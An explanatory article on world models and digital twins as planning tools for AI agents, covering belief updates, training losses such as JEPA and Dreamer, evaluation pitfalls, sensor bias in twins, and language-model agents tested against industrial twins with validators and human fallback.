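# World models and digital twins as planning tools for AI agents, and the ethics of acting on their predictions

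## What world models, digital twins and planning agents are

A world model is a model, learned from data, that predicts how an environment will change when an agent takes a given action. A digital twin is a model of one particular real system, such as a factory or bridge. Data from that system keep the twin up to date, and people or software use it to decide what to do to the system. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal over several steps. It can use either kind of model to simulate actions that could cost money or hurt someone before taking them.

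In *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a Stanford policy brief, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026) describe a wildfire approaching a suburb at night. The incident commander needs to know which roads are passable, which hospitals people can reach and where the power grid will fail next, and gets a separate forecast for each. A world model could combine these forecasts, and the commander could use it to test an evacuation plan before ordering the evacuation. The commander still chooses the plan in this example. A planning agent generates candidate plans itself, runs them through the model and acts on the one that scores best.

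### The loop of state, action and observation

Most of the vocabulary comes from a diagram that researchers have drawn for decades in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from trial, error and reward. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), by the computer scientist and company co-founder Fei-Fei Li, explains its terms. The state is a complete description of the world at a given moment, including every object's position and velocity. The agent has no direct access to the state, but it receives observations, such as camera pixels or sensor readings, that reveal part of it. The agent then acts, which changes the state and produces new observations, and the loop repeats.

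A transition model describes the step from one state to the next. It gives a probability for every state that might follow:

p(next state | state, action)

The bar means "given". Suppose a robot has to push a mug across a table. The model might give a gentle push a 95% chance of moving the mug further along upright and a 5% chance of tipping it over, and a hard push 70% and 30%. The robot's software can predict further ahead by feeding each predicted state back into the model with another action. The probability that the mug stays upright through ten gentle pushes is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, calls such a simulated sequence a rollout and keeps the word "trajectory" for a sequence that really happened.

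The action in the formula has to be something the agent does, not something it observes. Oh borrows this point from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who separates questions about association from questions about intervention. For example, people who have just taken aspirin are more likely than others to have a headache, so a model that had learned only which things occur together would be a poor guide to whether to take aspirin.

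The "world" need not be physical. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, counts software, social life and scientific experiments as worlds with their own rules. On a shopping site, for example, the state includes the contents of the basket, and the action may be a click. A language model used as a world model, called a language world model, predicts in text what the site will return.

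### What the agent cannot see

The diagram describes a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Partially observable" means that observations show only part of the state, and "Markov" means that the present state and action are enough to determine the probabilities of what comes next. Partial observability adds a second model, p(observation | state), and it means that the latest observation may not be enough to act on. For example, a photograph of a pole balancing on a cart does not show which way the pole is moving. Schmidhuber's 1990 paper *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* reported experiments in which the controller received the cart's position and the pole's angle but not their rates of change, so it had to infer the motion from earlier inputs. In the best runs, the time before failure rose from about 25 steps to more than 1,000, but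 the controller never balanced the pole indefinitely.

The textbook remedy is for the agent to keep a belief, meaning a probability for each state it might be in, and to revise it after every action and observation:

new belief in s′ ∝ p(observation | s′) × Σ p(s′ | s, action) × old belief in s

The sum runs over all the earlier states s and carries the old belief forward through the transition model. The first factor then gives more weight to the states that best explain what the agent has just observed. Suppose the robot's camera cannot show whether the mug is full, and the robot starts at even odds. It gives the mug a light nudge, which would make an empty mug slide 90% of the time and a full one 20%. If the mug slides, the probability that it is empty rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%.

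Many learned systems compress the history of observations and actions into a latent state, a compact internal description that serves the same purpose as such a table of probabilities (Chu and colleagues). With either approach, the model has to infer the unobserved parts of the present as well as predict the future. Oh gives the example of a photograph of a diver in mid-air. Anyone looking at it infers a pool below the frame and expects a splash. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) assigns both tasks to the world model. A plan can therefore fail even when the model has the physics exactly right, because the agent started from a wrong estimate of the current state.

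### Reacting and planning

LeCun distinguishes two ways for an agent to get from an observation to an action. In "Mode-1", the agent estimates the state, and a policy, a learned rule from states to actions, produces the action without any forecast. In "Mode-2", the agent proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the states that would follow, and a cost function scores those states. The agent then adjusts the sequence to lower the cost, repeating this as needed. It carries out only the first action or first few, observes the result and plans again. Control engineers have long used this method, which they call model predictive control.

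In the mug example, suppose the robot could get the mug across the table with either ten gentle pushes or three hard ones. The model predicts a 60% chance that the mug stays upright under the gentle plan and a 34% chance under the hard one. If the designers score plans only on spills, the robot pushes gently, but with the same forecast it may push hard if they score mostly on speed. This is a good reason to follow Chu and colleagues in treating the goal and the planner as separate from the world model. They point out that a weather emulator can be a world model with no planner attached. The separation also lets people ask, when an action turns out badly, whether the forecast was wrong or the goal was badly chosen.

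An agent can have a world model without using it to plan. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a controller to drive a car in a simple racing game. When the controller received only a compressed version of the current frame, it wobbled and averaged 632 points. Adding the internal state of a second network, trained to predict the next frame, raised the average to 906, just above the 900 needed to solve the game. The controller still did not compare possible futures while driving. Ha and Schmidhuber liken it to a baseball batter, who has no time to deliberate and swings based on a prediction.

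LeCun also describes recording the actions chosen in the slow mode and training a policy to reproduce them, so that the agent can later act without planning and with much less computation. A purely reactive agent trained this way may be repeating the mistakes of an old forecast, with no current forecast for anyone to inspect.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

| Kind of model | Where its behaviour comes from | What it represents | Typical weakness |
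|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built simulator | Equations and rules that specialists write | Any system the rules describe | Slow to build; wrong wherever the rules leave something out |
| Learned world model | Patterns in recorded observations and actions | Environments like those in its training data | Unreliable far from that data |
| Digital twin | Hand-written rules, learned patterns or both, plus data from the original | One particular system | Falls out of step with the original |
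| Realistic video generator | Patterns in images and video | How a scene would look | May ignore physics, or the action |

The rows overlap, because a factory simulator becomes a digital twin once engineers feed it readings from an actual factory and use it to run that factory, whether they wrote its rules by hand or trained it on data. Zhang and colleagues describe hand-built models of factories and cities as mature but slow to make, since specialists have to assemble each one. They expect learned models to make new environments quicker to create and update, but say the approach is at an early stage and short of physical data.

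Hand-written rules can still be wrong. Schmidhuber got his best pole-balancing results with what he called a "perfect model", which was written out as equations instead of learned. This was possible because the cart and pole were themselves simulated with known equations, and no one has such equations for a real hospital.

Video generators cause the most confusion because their output looks like evidence. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a generator can produce a photorealistic picture of a new hospital wing and capture nothing about how patients and equipment would move through it. They call this the visual plausibility trap. Chu and colleagues offer a way to avoid it by setting three conditions that a model must meet before anyone can plan with it. Its rollouts must stay usable over many steps, they must obey the rules of the domain, and a change of action must change the predicted future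 in a sensible direction. A model can meet one condition and fail another. For example, it can generate a long, coherent future that would have been the same whatever the agent did. Such a model is useless for planning, because if it predicts the same result for a gentle push and a hard one, the agent has no grounds for choosing between them.

Zhang and colleagues suggest testing coherence by moving an object, leaving the scene, and coming back to see whether the object is where you left it. Genie 3, Google DeepMind's generator of explorable scenes, could keep a world consistent for only a few minutes when it was released in 2025.

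### Renderers, simulators and planners

Li's June 2026 essay sorts what people call world models by their output. A renderer outputs observations, usually pixels for a human viewer. A simulator outputs state, meaning geometry and dynamics that a program can compute with. A planner takes an observation and a goal and outputs actions. If a cup is on a table, a renderer shows it from a new angle, a simulator computes what happens when something pushes it, and a planner moves a hand to pick it up. Renderers are the most commercially mature of the three and planners the least. Li acknowledges that almost all the impressive robot videos of the past two years show short tasks in constrained laboratory set-ups.

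The scheme is useful, but its "planner" category is broader than the usual meaning of the word. Li includes vision-language-action models, which are robot controllers that map images and an instruction directly to actions. Many of these choose actions without comparing predicted outcomes, so in LeCun's terms they are reactive.

Li also argues that simulation is the most central of the three, because both appearances and the consequences of actions follow from geometry and physics. That may be right, though Li's company, World Labs, sells a product in this category. The claim is also contestable, since Zhang and colleagues, including Li, note that some recent systems learn rendering, dynamics and control together and plan directly from the learned visual dynamics, without a separate simulator.

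### From Craik to LeCun

The idea of a world model is older than AI. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that thinking works by running a "small-scale model" of reality. A person translates events into symbols, works on the symbols and translates the result back, and so can find out whether a bridge will hold without sending a train over it. Craik based this account on machines such as Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, an arrangement of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like a tide but combines oscillations in the same way. He also noted that any model differs from its object and is therefore "bound somewhere to break down".

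According to LeCun, control engineers have used models since the 1950s to predict the next state from the current state and an action. Early AI planning also relied on hand-written models, according to *Business World Model* (2026). Learned models arrived around 1990. Schmidhuber trained one neural network to predict an agent's next inputs, including its "pain" and "pleasure" signals, and used it to improve a second network, the controller, which chose the actions. His paper lists ways this can go wrong. The model "may be wrong", or the controller may repeat one action for ever, so that the model never learns what the alternatives would have done. *Planning with an Adaptive World Model* (Thrun, Möller and Linden, 1990) describes a system that learned a model by interaction and optimised plans through a chain of copies of it.

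Ha and Schmidhuber brought the approach to raw video in 2018. In one experiment, they trained a controller entirely inside a learned imitation of a shooting game, which they called a dream, and then moved it to the actual game. There it survived about 1,100 frames on average, above the 750 that counted as success. LeCun's 2022 paper proposed a design for autonomous machines centred on prediction, in which the machine predicts abstract representations rather than pixels. LeCun claims little novelty for the parts. In *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), Dawid and LeCun compare the design to model predictive control and say the key difference is the learned world model.

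That difference makes Craik's warning more pressing, because nobody wrote the rules of a learned model and nobody can simply read them to find where they break down. Ha and Schmidhuber also trained a controller in a version of the dream with almost no randomness, where the monsters never fired. It survived an average of 2,086 frames there, out of a possible 2,100. In the actual game it survived 193, fewer than the 210 that random moves achieved.

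Losing a game harms no one, but Zhang and colleagues consider more serious cases, such as a car that misreads a construction zone or a hospital logistics system that blocks access to critical equipment. When an agent acts on a forecast that may be false, these cases raise the questions of how people can catch the error before it does harm and who is responsible if they don't.

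## How a world model is trained

Training starts with a recording of something acting, such as a robot pushing mugs. The recording contains each sensor reading, the action that followed and the next reading. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes this as a trajectory, o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁ and so on, where each o is an observation and each a is an action. Engineers cut the trajectory into many small examples. Each example's input is the history up to some moment plus the action at that moment, and its target is the next observation.

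A neural network takes the input and assigns probabilities to possible next observations. Training adjusts the network's parameters, θ, so that the outcomes in the log become as probable as possible:

maximise over θ: Σ log p_θ(next observation | history, action)

Suppose the log contains a hard push that tipped the mug over, and the untrained network gives that outcome a probability of 1%. The example adds log 0.01, or about −4.6, to the sum. At a probability of 30% it would add only about −1.2, so training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability. Hard pushes that left the mug upright lower it, and with enough examples the prediction settles near the true frequency of tipping.

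To predict what a different action would do, the agent keeps the present history and swaps in that action, even if nobody has tried it at that moment. The prediction can be misleading for the same reason as in the aspirin example. Suppose the robot's operators pushed hard only when they knew the mug was empty, and the camera could not see inside. Hard pushes would appear harmless in the log, so the model would predict that they are harmless for a full mug too.

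### Three things to predict

The most direct approach is to predict the camera image. A simple version outputs one image and is trained to minimise its squared difference from the real one, pixel by pixel. If a mug is equally likely to fall left or right, the image that minimises this error is the average of the two outcomes, with a faint mug on each side. Newer models avoid this blur by generating one possible future at a time. Many use diffusion, in which the network learns to remove noise from corrupted video and can then generate new video starting from noise.

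A model that predicts pixels keeps everything the camera recorded, and people can watch its predictions, but it needs a lot of computation. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) point out in *V-JEPA 2* that such a model has to predict the precise location of each blade of grass in a field, which rarely matters to a plan. A planner that compares hundreds of action sequences also has to generate a video for each one.

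The Dreamer line of models, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues began in 2020, predicts a latent state z and a reward instead. At every step an encoder combines the previous z, the previous action and the new observation into a new z. The loss, meaning the quantity that training makes as small as possible, adds up three errors:

loss = error in rebuilding the observation from z + error in predicting the reward from z + gap between the z predicted in advance and the z computed once the observation arrives

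The last term allows the model to run without a camera. Software can roll z forward one action at a time and add up the predicted rewards without drawing an image. Dreamer trains a policy on these imagined rollouts. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) explain in *LeWorldModel* that once training ends, the policy acts directly and no longer needs the model.

Because the model must rebuild the observation from z, z has to keep much of the visible scene. Some related models drop the reconstruction term and learn only from rewards or similar measures of success. This saves capacity, but z can then lose anything that does not affect the reward. If the designers set no penalty for spills, z may not record whether the mug is full, and nobody can then use the model to predict spills. Chu and colleagues want the goal kept separate from the world model, but in these models the choice of goal affects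 what the model can represent. Training them also requires recordings with reward labels, which ordinary video does not have.

Joint-embedding models predict representations of observations rather than images or rewards. They follow LeCun's 2022 design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder turns the current observation and the next one into lists of numbers, called representations. A predictor then uses the current representation and the action to predict the next representation. The loss is the distance between the predicted representation and the actual one, so the encoder can leave out details such as the grass in an image.

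Unfortunately it is also free to leave out everything. An encoder that gives every image the same representation makes prediction perfect and useless, a failure that researchers call collapse. V-JEPA 2, from Meta, guards against it with a modified target. Training hides patches of a video and has the predictor fill in their representations:

minimise | P(E(video with gaps), positions of the gaps) − Ē(full video) |

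E is the encoder, P is the predictor, and Ē is a copy of the encoder whose parameters are a slow-moving average of E's. Training treats Ē's output as fixed, so it cannot reduce the loss by moving the target towards the prediction. This works in practice, but Maes and colleagues note that researchers have a limited theoretical understanding of why.

Their own model, LeWorldModel, has a simpler loss:

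loss = ‖predicted z − actual z‖² + 0.1 × SIGReg

SIGReg measures how far the representations in a batch are from a bell-shaped distribution by projecting them onto 1,024 random directions and testing each projection. A collapsed encoder would produce a spike in every direction and be penalized heavily. The model has 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. It planned up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, a latent model built on a large pretrained image encoder.

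The weakness of the joint-embedding approach is that an encoder can keep the predictable features of a scene and discard something that planning needs, as Zhu warns. Maes and colleagues tested LeWorldModel by making an object jump to a random place and, separately, by abruptly changing its colour. Each time, they measured the gap between the model's predictions and what happened. The jump produced a clear spike in all three test environments, while the colour change produced a smaller rise that was not statistically significant. A weak response to colour is acceptable for pushing blocks, but it would be worrying in a model that had to deal with warning lights.

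### Why recorded actions are scarce

The internet holds a vast amount of video, but almost none of it comes with action data. A cooking video shows a hand lifting a pan, but not the forces or the motor commands that would make a robot do the same. Someone has to run a real robot in real time to record those. For V-JEPA 2, Assran and colleagues pretrained the encoder on more than a million hours of video, then froze it and trained an action-conditioned predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. They call the robot data "unlabeled", meaning that it has no task labels or rewards, though it does include the actions.

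A model trained on video alone learns p(next observation | past observations), which, as Zhu points out, averages over the actions people took in the videos. Suppose 90% of the pushes were gentle and 10% were hard, and that, as in the earlier example, the mug stays upright after 95% of gentle pushes and 70% of hard ones. The model would put the chance of the mug staying upright at 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70%, or 92.5%, whichever push the agent was considering.

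Researchers have several ways to get more out of video. One is to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers the action between two successive observations, and use it to label videos with those actions. This helps less when several actions lead to similar images. Another is to have the model learn its own set of "latent actions" from unlabelled video, as the first version of Genie did. People could use these to steer the generated scene, but Zhu notes that it remains difficult to connect latent actions to commands a real machine can execute.

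Even recordings with actions are hard to combine because datasets represent actions differently. In one, [2, 4] may mean a movement across and up, while in another, [4] means a force. *LaLa-World* (Song, Gu and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by turning the numbers into text, such as "move 2 left and 4 up". The model could then learn from seven simulation and robot datasets together, along with captioned videos and pairs of images with editing instructions. It reached an average success rate of 72% on five simulated planning tasks, compared with 65% for the best model trained separately on each domain.

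More recordings help little if they all show the same kind of behaviour, which is often the case because people record competent work and avoid breaking expensive equipment. Suppose a log has 9,980 gentle pushes and 20 hard ones. It gives the tipping rate for gentle pushes to within about half a percentage point, but for hard pushes only to within about 20 points, so a true rate of 30% could easily look like 15%. Hard pushes are also only 0.2% of the training examples, so treating them as gentle adds little to the training loss. If the log had no hard pushes, the training objective would not constrain predictions about them, and the network would extrapolate from gentle ones.

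Maes and colleagues say that their training data need not show good behaviour, as long as the data "sufficiently cover the environment dynamics". That condition is reasonable in a simulator, where a crash harms no one, but it is much harder to meet with cars or patients. Data from those settings include few examples of dangerous actions, so a planner's forecasts are least reliable for the actions it most needs to rule out.

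### Where the leading systems stand in late 2026

Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* announcement describes a model that generates explorable scenes with sound, which the user can change with text while they run. It lists several limits: objects can drift or change as a session goes on, interactions between several agents are still hard to model, and the model cannot simulate real locations with perfect accuracy or support more than about a minute of continuous interaction.

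The announcement says little about planning. In its robotics example, another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, writes a multi-step plan and passes the steps to Genie 4 as captions while the scene renders. The plan therefore exists before the simulation starts, and the video may show the robot succeeding because the captions describe success. Google DeepMind gives no success rate for agents that choose actions by comparing Genie 4's predictions. An earlier test was better designed for this purpose. According to TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*, Google connected Genie 3 to an agent called SIMA and gave Genie 3 the agent's actions but not the agent's goal, so the simulation could not simply depict the goal being met.

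World Labs' *Atlas*, released in September 2026, generates up to a minute of high-resolution video and reconstructs real places in 3D from a few photographs. World Labs names robot planning as one purpose of world models, but it puts the most emphasis on control over the camera. Moving a camera changes the view without moving any objects, so accuracy at this is weak evidence of whether the model would correctly predict what happens when a robot pushes something.

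Developers of latent models have published more evidence about control, though the tasks are modest. Assran and colleagues used V-JEPA 2 to plan for robot arms in two laboratories where they had collected no training data. Given images of the goal, the arms picked up and placed objects. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) later tested the released action-conditioned model on recordings from a different robot. When the target was one step ahead, the model favoured the action the robot had actually taken, but at ten steps it did little better than chance.

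They also compared five pretrained encoders, using the same predictor design for each. V-JEPA 2.1, the successor to V-JEPA 2, was the only encoder among the best two in all three comparisons. They do not attribute this result to its training objective alone, because the encoders also differ in their data and format.

Rankings of world models depend heavily on the experimental set-up. Maes and colleagues reported that LeWorldModel beat DINO-WM at Push-T, a task in which the agent pushes a block into position. Song and colleagues, including Maes, measured 59% for LeWorldModel and 66% for DINO-WM on a task of the same name. They also measured an average of only 30% for DreamerV3, but they trained it without rewards, one of the main signals it was designed to use.

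### Predictions that look right and are wrong

World Labs' model Atlas generated an aerial view of a garden from one ground-level photograph. The garden was accurate, but everything around it was invented. Atlas needed photographs of the cottage next door and the main house to get the whole scene right. The invented version might do just as well for a film, but someone planning a route to the house could not tell from the image which parts were real.

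Errors can also be too small to notice. In a 256 by 256 pixel image, the gap between a gripper and a mug might cover 50 pixels, less than 0.1% of the image. A model can get the other 99.9% right and still predict a successful grasp when the gripper would miss the mug. Latent models have a similar problem. When Maes and colleagues turned LeWorldModel's predictions back into images, the images had the right overall layout but did not fully preserve some details, such as the angle of the robot's gripper.

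People who evaluate these models do not always look for such errors. Chu and colleagues observe that vision researchers may judge a world model by the quality of its frames, while reinforcement learning researchers ask whether it improves performance on a task. Two papers can therefore both report strong progress without reporting any of the same measurements. Assran and colleagues similarly complain that earlier work on video models for robots often measured visual quality rather than planning.

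In the most direct comparison, Song and colleagues built a video-generation model as a baseline and gave it the same data, image encoder and language descriptions as their latent model. The latent model planned about as well or somewhat better (the paper describes the result both ways), took a sixth of the resources to train and planned 13.9 times faster. Good planning evidently does not require a model that generates convincing video. However, this is a single comparison with a baseline the team built itself, and it does not show whether video models that generate better-looking video also plan better.

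Alrasheed and colleagues found that more accurate prediction may not improve planning. Making the predictor 81 times larger improved its accuracy but did not extend the distance over which it could guide a planner. They then replaced the predictor with the simulator, which makes no errors. The planner looked five steps ahead and chose the actions that brought the scene closest to a target. It succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away, but only 41% when the target was twenty steps away. A robot sometimes has to move away from a target to reach it, for instance to position its gripper, and a planner that looks only five steps ahead for the closest match will reject the detour. Testing a model's images or accuracy alone therefore cannot show how well an agent will act with it.

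### World models inside general agents

An agent can contain a world model even if nobody set out to train one. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour does not need a world model, because the world is its own best model. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can reliably achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its behaviour contains an accurate model of its environment. An outsider can recover that model just by giving the agent goals and watching what it does first.

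The proof relies on giving the agent a choice. Suppose an experimenter wants to know how often a gentle push tips the mug. The agent can meet its goal in two ways: press a green button and then have at most k of the next 100 pushes tip the mug, or press a red button and then have more than k tip it. A competent agent picks whichever is more likely to succeed, so its first press shows which outcome is more likely. The experimenter repeats this for every k from 0 to 100. If the true rate is 5%, an ideal agent presses red up to k = 4 and green from k = 5 onwards, so the experimenter can infer the rate from where the agent switches.

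The theorem limits the error in each recovered probability:

error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here P is the true probability and n is the largest number of steps in the goals that the agent can handle. The agent's chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within about 7.5 percentage points of the true probability for an event with a 50% chance, and within about 3.2 points for one with a 5% chance. In the second case, the error can be nearly two thirds of the probability itself. The guarantee is therefore weakest, relative to the probability, for rare events, which include most accidents. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent may not have to learn some low-probability transitions at all.

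The assumptions are strong. The agent observes the full state and does not act at random. The environment has a finite number of states, its rules never change, and every state is reachable from every other, which rules out irreversible changes such as a mug breaking. The agent must also handle goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not have learned anything about the transition probabilities. They relaxed one condition in an experiment with 20 states and five actions. Their agent failed completely at some goals, but they could still recover a model with a low average error.

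*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state. Cifuentes points out that the goals in the proof still refer to the hidden state, so an agent can achieve one without any sign that it has done so. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent can be optimal with no knowledge of the underlying world. The goal images given to V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel specify only what the agent should observe, so the extended theorem does not directly cover agents that pursue them.

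The theorem shows that an agent's policy encodes the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. The information could still be valuable if the agent is purely reactive, and Richens and colleagues suggest extracting a model from such an agent to check its behaviour. They leave scalable methods to future work. Their current algorithm builds its questions from a list of the environment's possible states, which is not available for a setting such as a hospital corridor.

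## How a digital twin is kept in step with its original

A world model trained on recordings of many mugs predicts how mugs in general behave, but a digital twin has to predict the behaviour of one particular thing, which may wear out, break or be repaired after engineers build the model. For this reason, a committee of the US National Academies, in *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), puts a two-way link between the twin and its original at the centre of its definition. By this definition, a digital twin imitates a natural, engineered or social system, takes in data from it as it changes, makes predictions about it and informs decisions.

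The definition requires a digital twin to make predictions, which excludes a dashboard that only shows live data, but the link need not be fast or automatic. The committee's examples include a twin that controls a wind farm in real time and a twin of a cancer patient that doctors update after a scan and then use to plan treatment. A person can make the decision using the twin's recommendations, share it with the software or leave it entirely to the software.

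The term "digital twin" emerged around 2010 at NASA, which early on defined it as an "ultra-realistic" simulation that would mirror the life of a vehicle. The National Academies committee asks instead that a twin be fit for purpose, with as much detail as the decision requires. A twin used to schedule wing inspections has to track cracks in the wing but can ignore the cabin.

### Predict, measure, correct, decide

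*A Probabilistic Graphical Model Foundation for Enabling Predictive Digital Twins at Scale* (Kapteyn, Pretorius and Willcox, 2020) describes the link between a twin and its original with six quantities, using a small drone as an example. The physical state is the actual condition of the airframe, which nobody can observe completely. The digital state is a short list of numbers that represents this condition, such as the stiffness of the wing. Observations come from strain gauges, which measure how much the wing's surface stretches. The quantities of interest are those the decision depends on, here the strain the model computes across the wing. The control input is the next manoeuvre, and the reward is a score for the result.

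At each step the twin's software predicts how the digital state has changed since the last action, takes a measurement, corrects the prediction and chooses the next action. The first three steps form a Bayesian update:

p(dₜ | dₜ₋₁, uₜ₋₁, oₜ) ∝ p(oₜ | dₜ) × p(dₜ | dₜ₋₁, uₜ₋₁)

Here d is the digital state, u the control input and o the observation. The robot used the same rule to work out whether a mug was full, and this version applies it to the parameters of one machine. The last factor is the prediction, and the one before it is the correction.

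If the errors in the prediction and the measurement both follow a bell curve, the update is simple arithmetic. Suppose the twin of a chemical tank predicts a temperature of 80 degrees with a variance of 4, and a sensor reads 86 with a variance of 2. Variance is the average squared error, so the typical error is 2 degrees for the prediction and about 1.4 degrees for the sensor.

correction weight = 4 / (4 + 2) = 4/6

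new estimate = 80 + 4/6 × (86 − 80) = 84

new variance = (1 − 4/6) × 4 = 1.33

The estimate is closer to the sensor's reading than to the model's prediction because the sensor is more precise. Its variance is smaller than that of either the reading or the prediction because it combines two independent sources of information. The variance grows again before the next reading, as the tank gains or loses heat in ways the model does not capture.

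### When the sensor is wrong

This arithmetic assumes that the sensor's errors average out to zero. Suppose the tank is at 80 degrees, exactly as the twin predicted, but the sensor always reads 6 degrees too high. The correction then makes the twin's estimate wrong by 4 degrees. The calculated variance still falls to 1.33, because its formula does not include the reading. With that variance, an error this large should happen only about once in 2,000 updates.

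More readings make the error worse. If the tank stays at 80 and the variance grows back to 4 before each reading, the estimate rises from 84 to 85.3 to 85.8 and settles at 86. The gap between prediction and reading shrinks from 6 degrees to 2 and then to 0.7. The first gap is about two and a half times its expected size, so an alarm for unusual gaps might catch it, but by the third reading the twin and the sensor appear to agree closely. A sensor that drifts by a fraction of a degree each day might never set off the alarm.

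The error then affects the tank itself. A controller that has to hold the tank at 80 degrees will cool it until the estimate is 80, when the true temperature is about 74. The operator's screen will show the tank at its target temperature, and the sensor reading will match. A second thermometer of a different type would probably reveal the error, but another from the same faulty batch might not.

Kapteyn and colleagues make the same assumption about the drone, treating each of its 24 strain gauge readings as the true strain plus independent noise that averages zero. Combining the 24 readings cuts the random error to about a fifth of a single gauge's, but does not reduce an error they all share, such as one caused by the wing warming up.

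### A twin that flies a drone

Kapteyn and colleagues fitted the twin to a particular drone by measuring its wings, hanging weights of up to a kilogram near a wing tip and recording how far the wing bent. The carbon fibre was 0.73% stiffer than the design figure. They also made the wing vibrate to estimate its damping and the masses of parts the model had left out.

In a simulated mission, the drone makes a series of turns, either gentle or steep. Steep turns are quicker but put more load on the wing. In the twin's model, each of two weak regions has a 5% chance of losing another fifth of its original stiffness in a gentle turn and a 10% chance in a steep one. Suppose the strain readings after a steep turn are 20 times as likely if one region has weakened further than if it hasn't. The update then raises the probability of further weakening there from 10% to 69%.

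Before the mission, the software computed a policy of turning steeply until the first region had lost 60% of its stiffness, then turning gently. During the mission, the twin issued the commands with no person in the loop. It switched to gentle turns within two time steps of the true damage reaching that threshold. Its damage estimate was much less certain for the second region, because the gauges gave less information about it.

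The result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. Kapteyn and colleagues deliberately gave the twin slightly wrong figures for the sensor noise and the spread of damage. But they generated the strain readings from the twin's own structural model, so the twin could not be wrong about how a given amount of damage affects strain. They list errors in the model itself among the open problems.

The damage probabilities also stayed fixed throughout the mission. *Adaptive digital twins for predictive decision-making* (2025) describes a twin that learns such probabilities during use, again by Bayesian updating. A twin might start with evidence equivalent to 2 damaging turns in 20. If 6 of the next 20 steep turns caused damage, its estimate would rise from 10% to 20% (8 in 40), and a planner using it would have reason to switch to gentle turns sooner.

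### Connecting language-model agents to industrial twins

The drone's planner chose between two turns using a formula, but a factory has many machines with different data formats, and its managers may want to give instructions in ordinary language. Engineers have therefore started connecting language models to twins. Xia's doctoral thesis, *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), divides the twin's role into "representation" and "service". Representation gives the language model a description of the plant, including current sensor readings and what each machine can do. Service gives it functions to call, one of which might start a conveyor. The language model has to reply in a fixed format so that ordinary software can turn the reply into a command.

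Xia's prototypes mostly produced correct commands and plans that the equipment could carry out. But an agent connected this way gets all its information about the plant from the twin. If the twin shows 84 degrees when the tank is at 80, even an agent that reasons well will plan for 84. Xia therefore lists dependence on precise digital representations as a limitation and says that people still need to intervene in safety-critical conditions.

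In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) also use the twin to test actions. When a monitoring program detects a deviation in the plant, a language-model agent proposes a response and the twin simulates it. A validator checks the result against the plant's limits. If the result breaks a limit, another agent adds the reason to the prompt and the first agent tries again. After a set number of failures, control passes to a conservative backup program or a human operator.

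They tested planning and control separately. For planning, they generated 180 random maps of plant states and asked language models for a route from a fault back to normal operation. Two OpenAI models from 2024 always found a valid route within five retries. A route was valid if the map allowed it, so this test could not show what happens when the map of a real plant is wrong. For control, an agent adjusted two heaters on a laboratory device to hold an average temperature despite persistent disturbances. It did about as well as PID control, a standard method that corrects errors with a short formula. The agent made the decisions in this test, subject to the validator.

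PID control is cheap and predictable, so matching its performance is a weak reason to use a language model to control a heater. A better reason would be the ability to recover from faults nobody planned for, which the heater experiment did not test.

It also matters whether the agent finds its mistakes before or after acting. In *Grounding Language Models with Semantic Digital Twins for Robotic Planning* (Naeem, Melnik and Beetz, 2025), a language model planned 14 household tasks in a simulated home, such as putting a rinsed knife in a drawer. When an action failed, the model received the error and suggested another. It completed all 14 tasks, but only four without any correction. In a real kitchen, some of the failed attempts might have broken something. The paper's "semantic digital twin" is a set of rules about what each kind of object can do. It has no physical original, so it would not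 meet the National Academies' definition.

### Measured results and who decided

Outside these prototypes, most measured results come from twins without a language-model agent. *Digital twin lets operators supervise bottling equipment in laboratory test* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a virtual bottling system that researchers at two Ecuadorian universities connected to working equipment. Operators completed 99 of 100 command cycles, and the resulting machine state appeared in the twin an average of 302 milliseconds after a request. People chose the commands, and the industrial controller still governed the machinery. The test measured how well the link works, not the quality of a twin's advice. With only 100 cycles, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 5%.

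Commercial claims are larger and harder to check. Blake (2026) reports in *Manufacturing AI Boosts PepsiCo Output 20%* that a PepsiCo plant that makes Gatorade increased its throughput by 20% within three months of getting a digital twin. The figure comes from Siemens, which supplied some of the technology. A before-and-after comparison at one plant cannot separate the twin's effect from the effects of other changes in those months. It also doesn't show how far staff followed the twin's recommendations.

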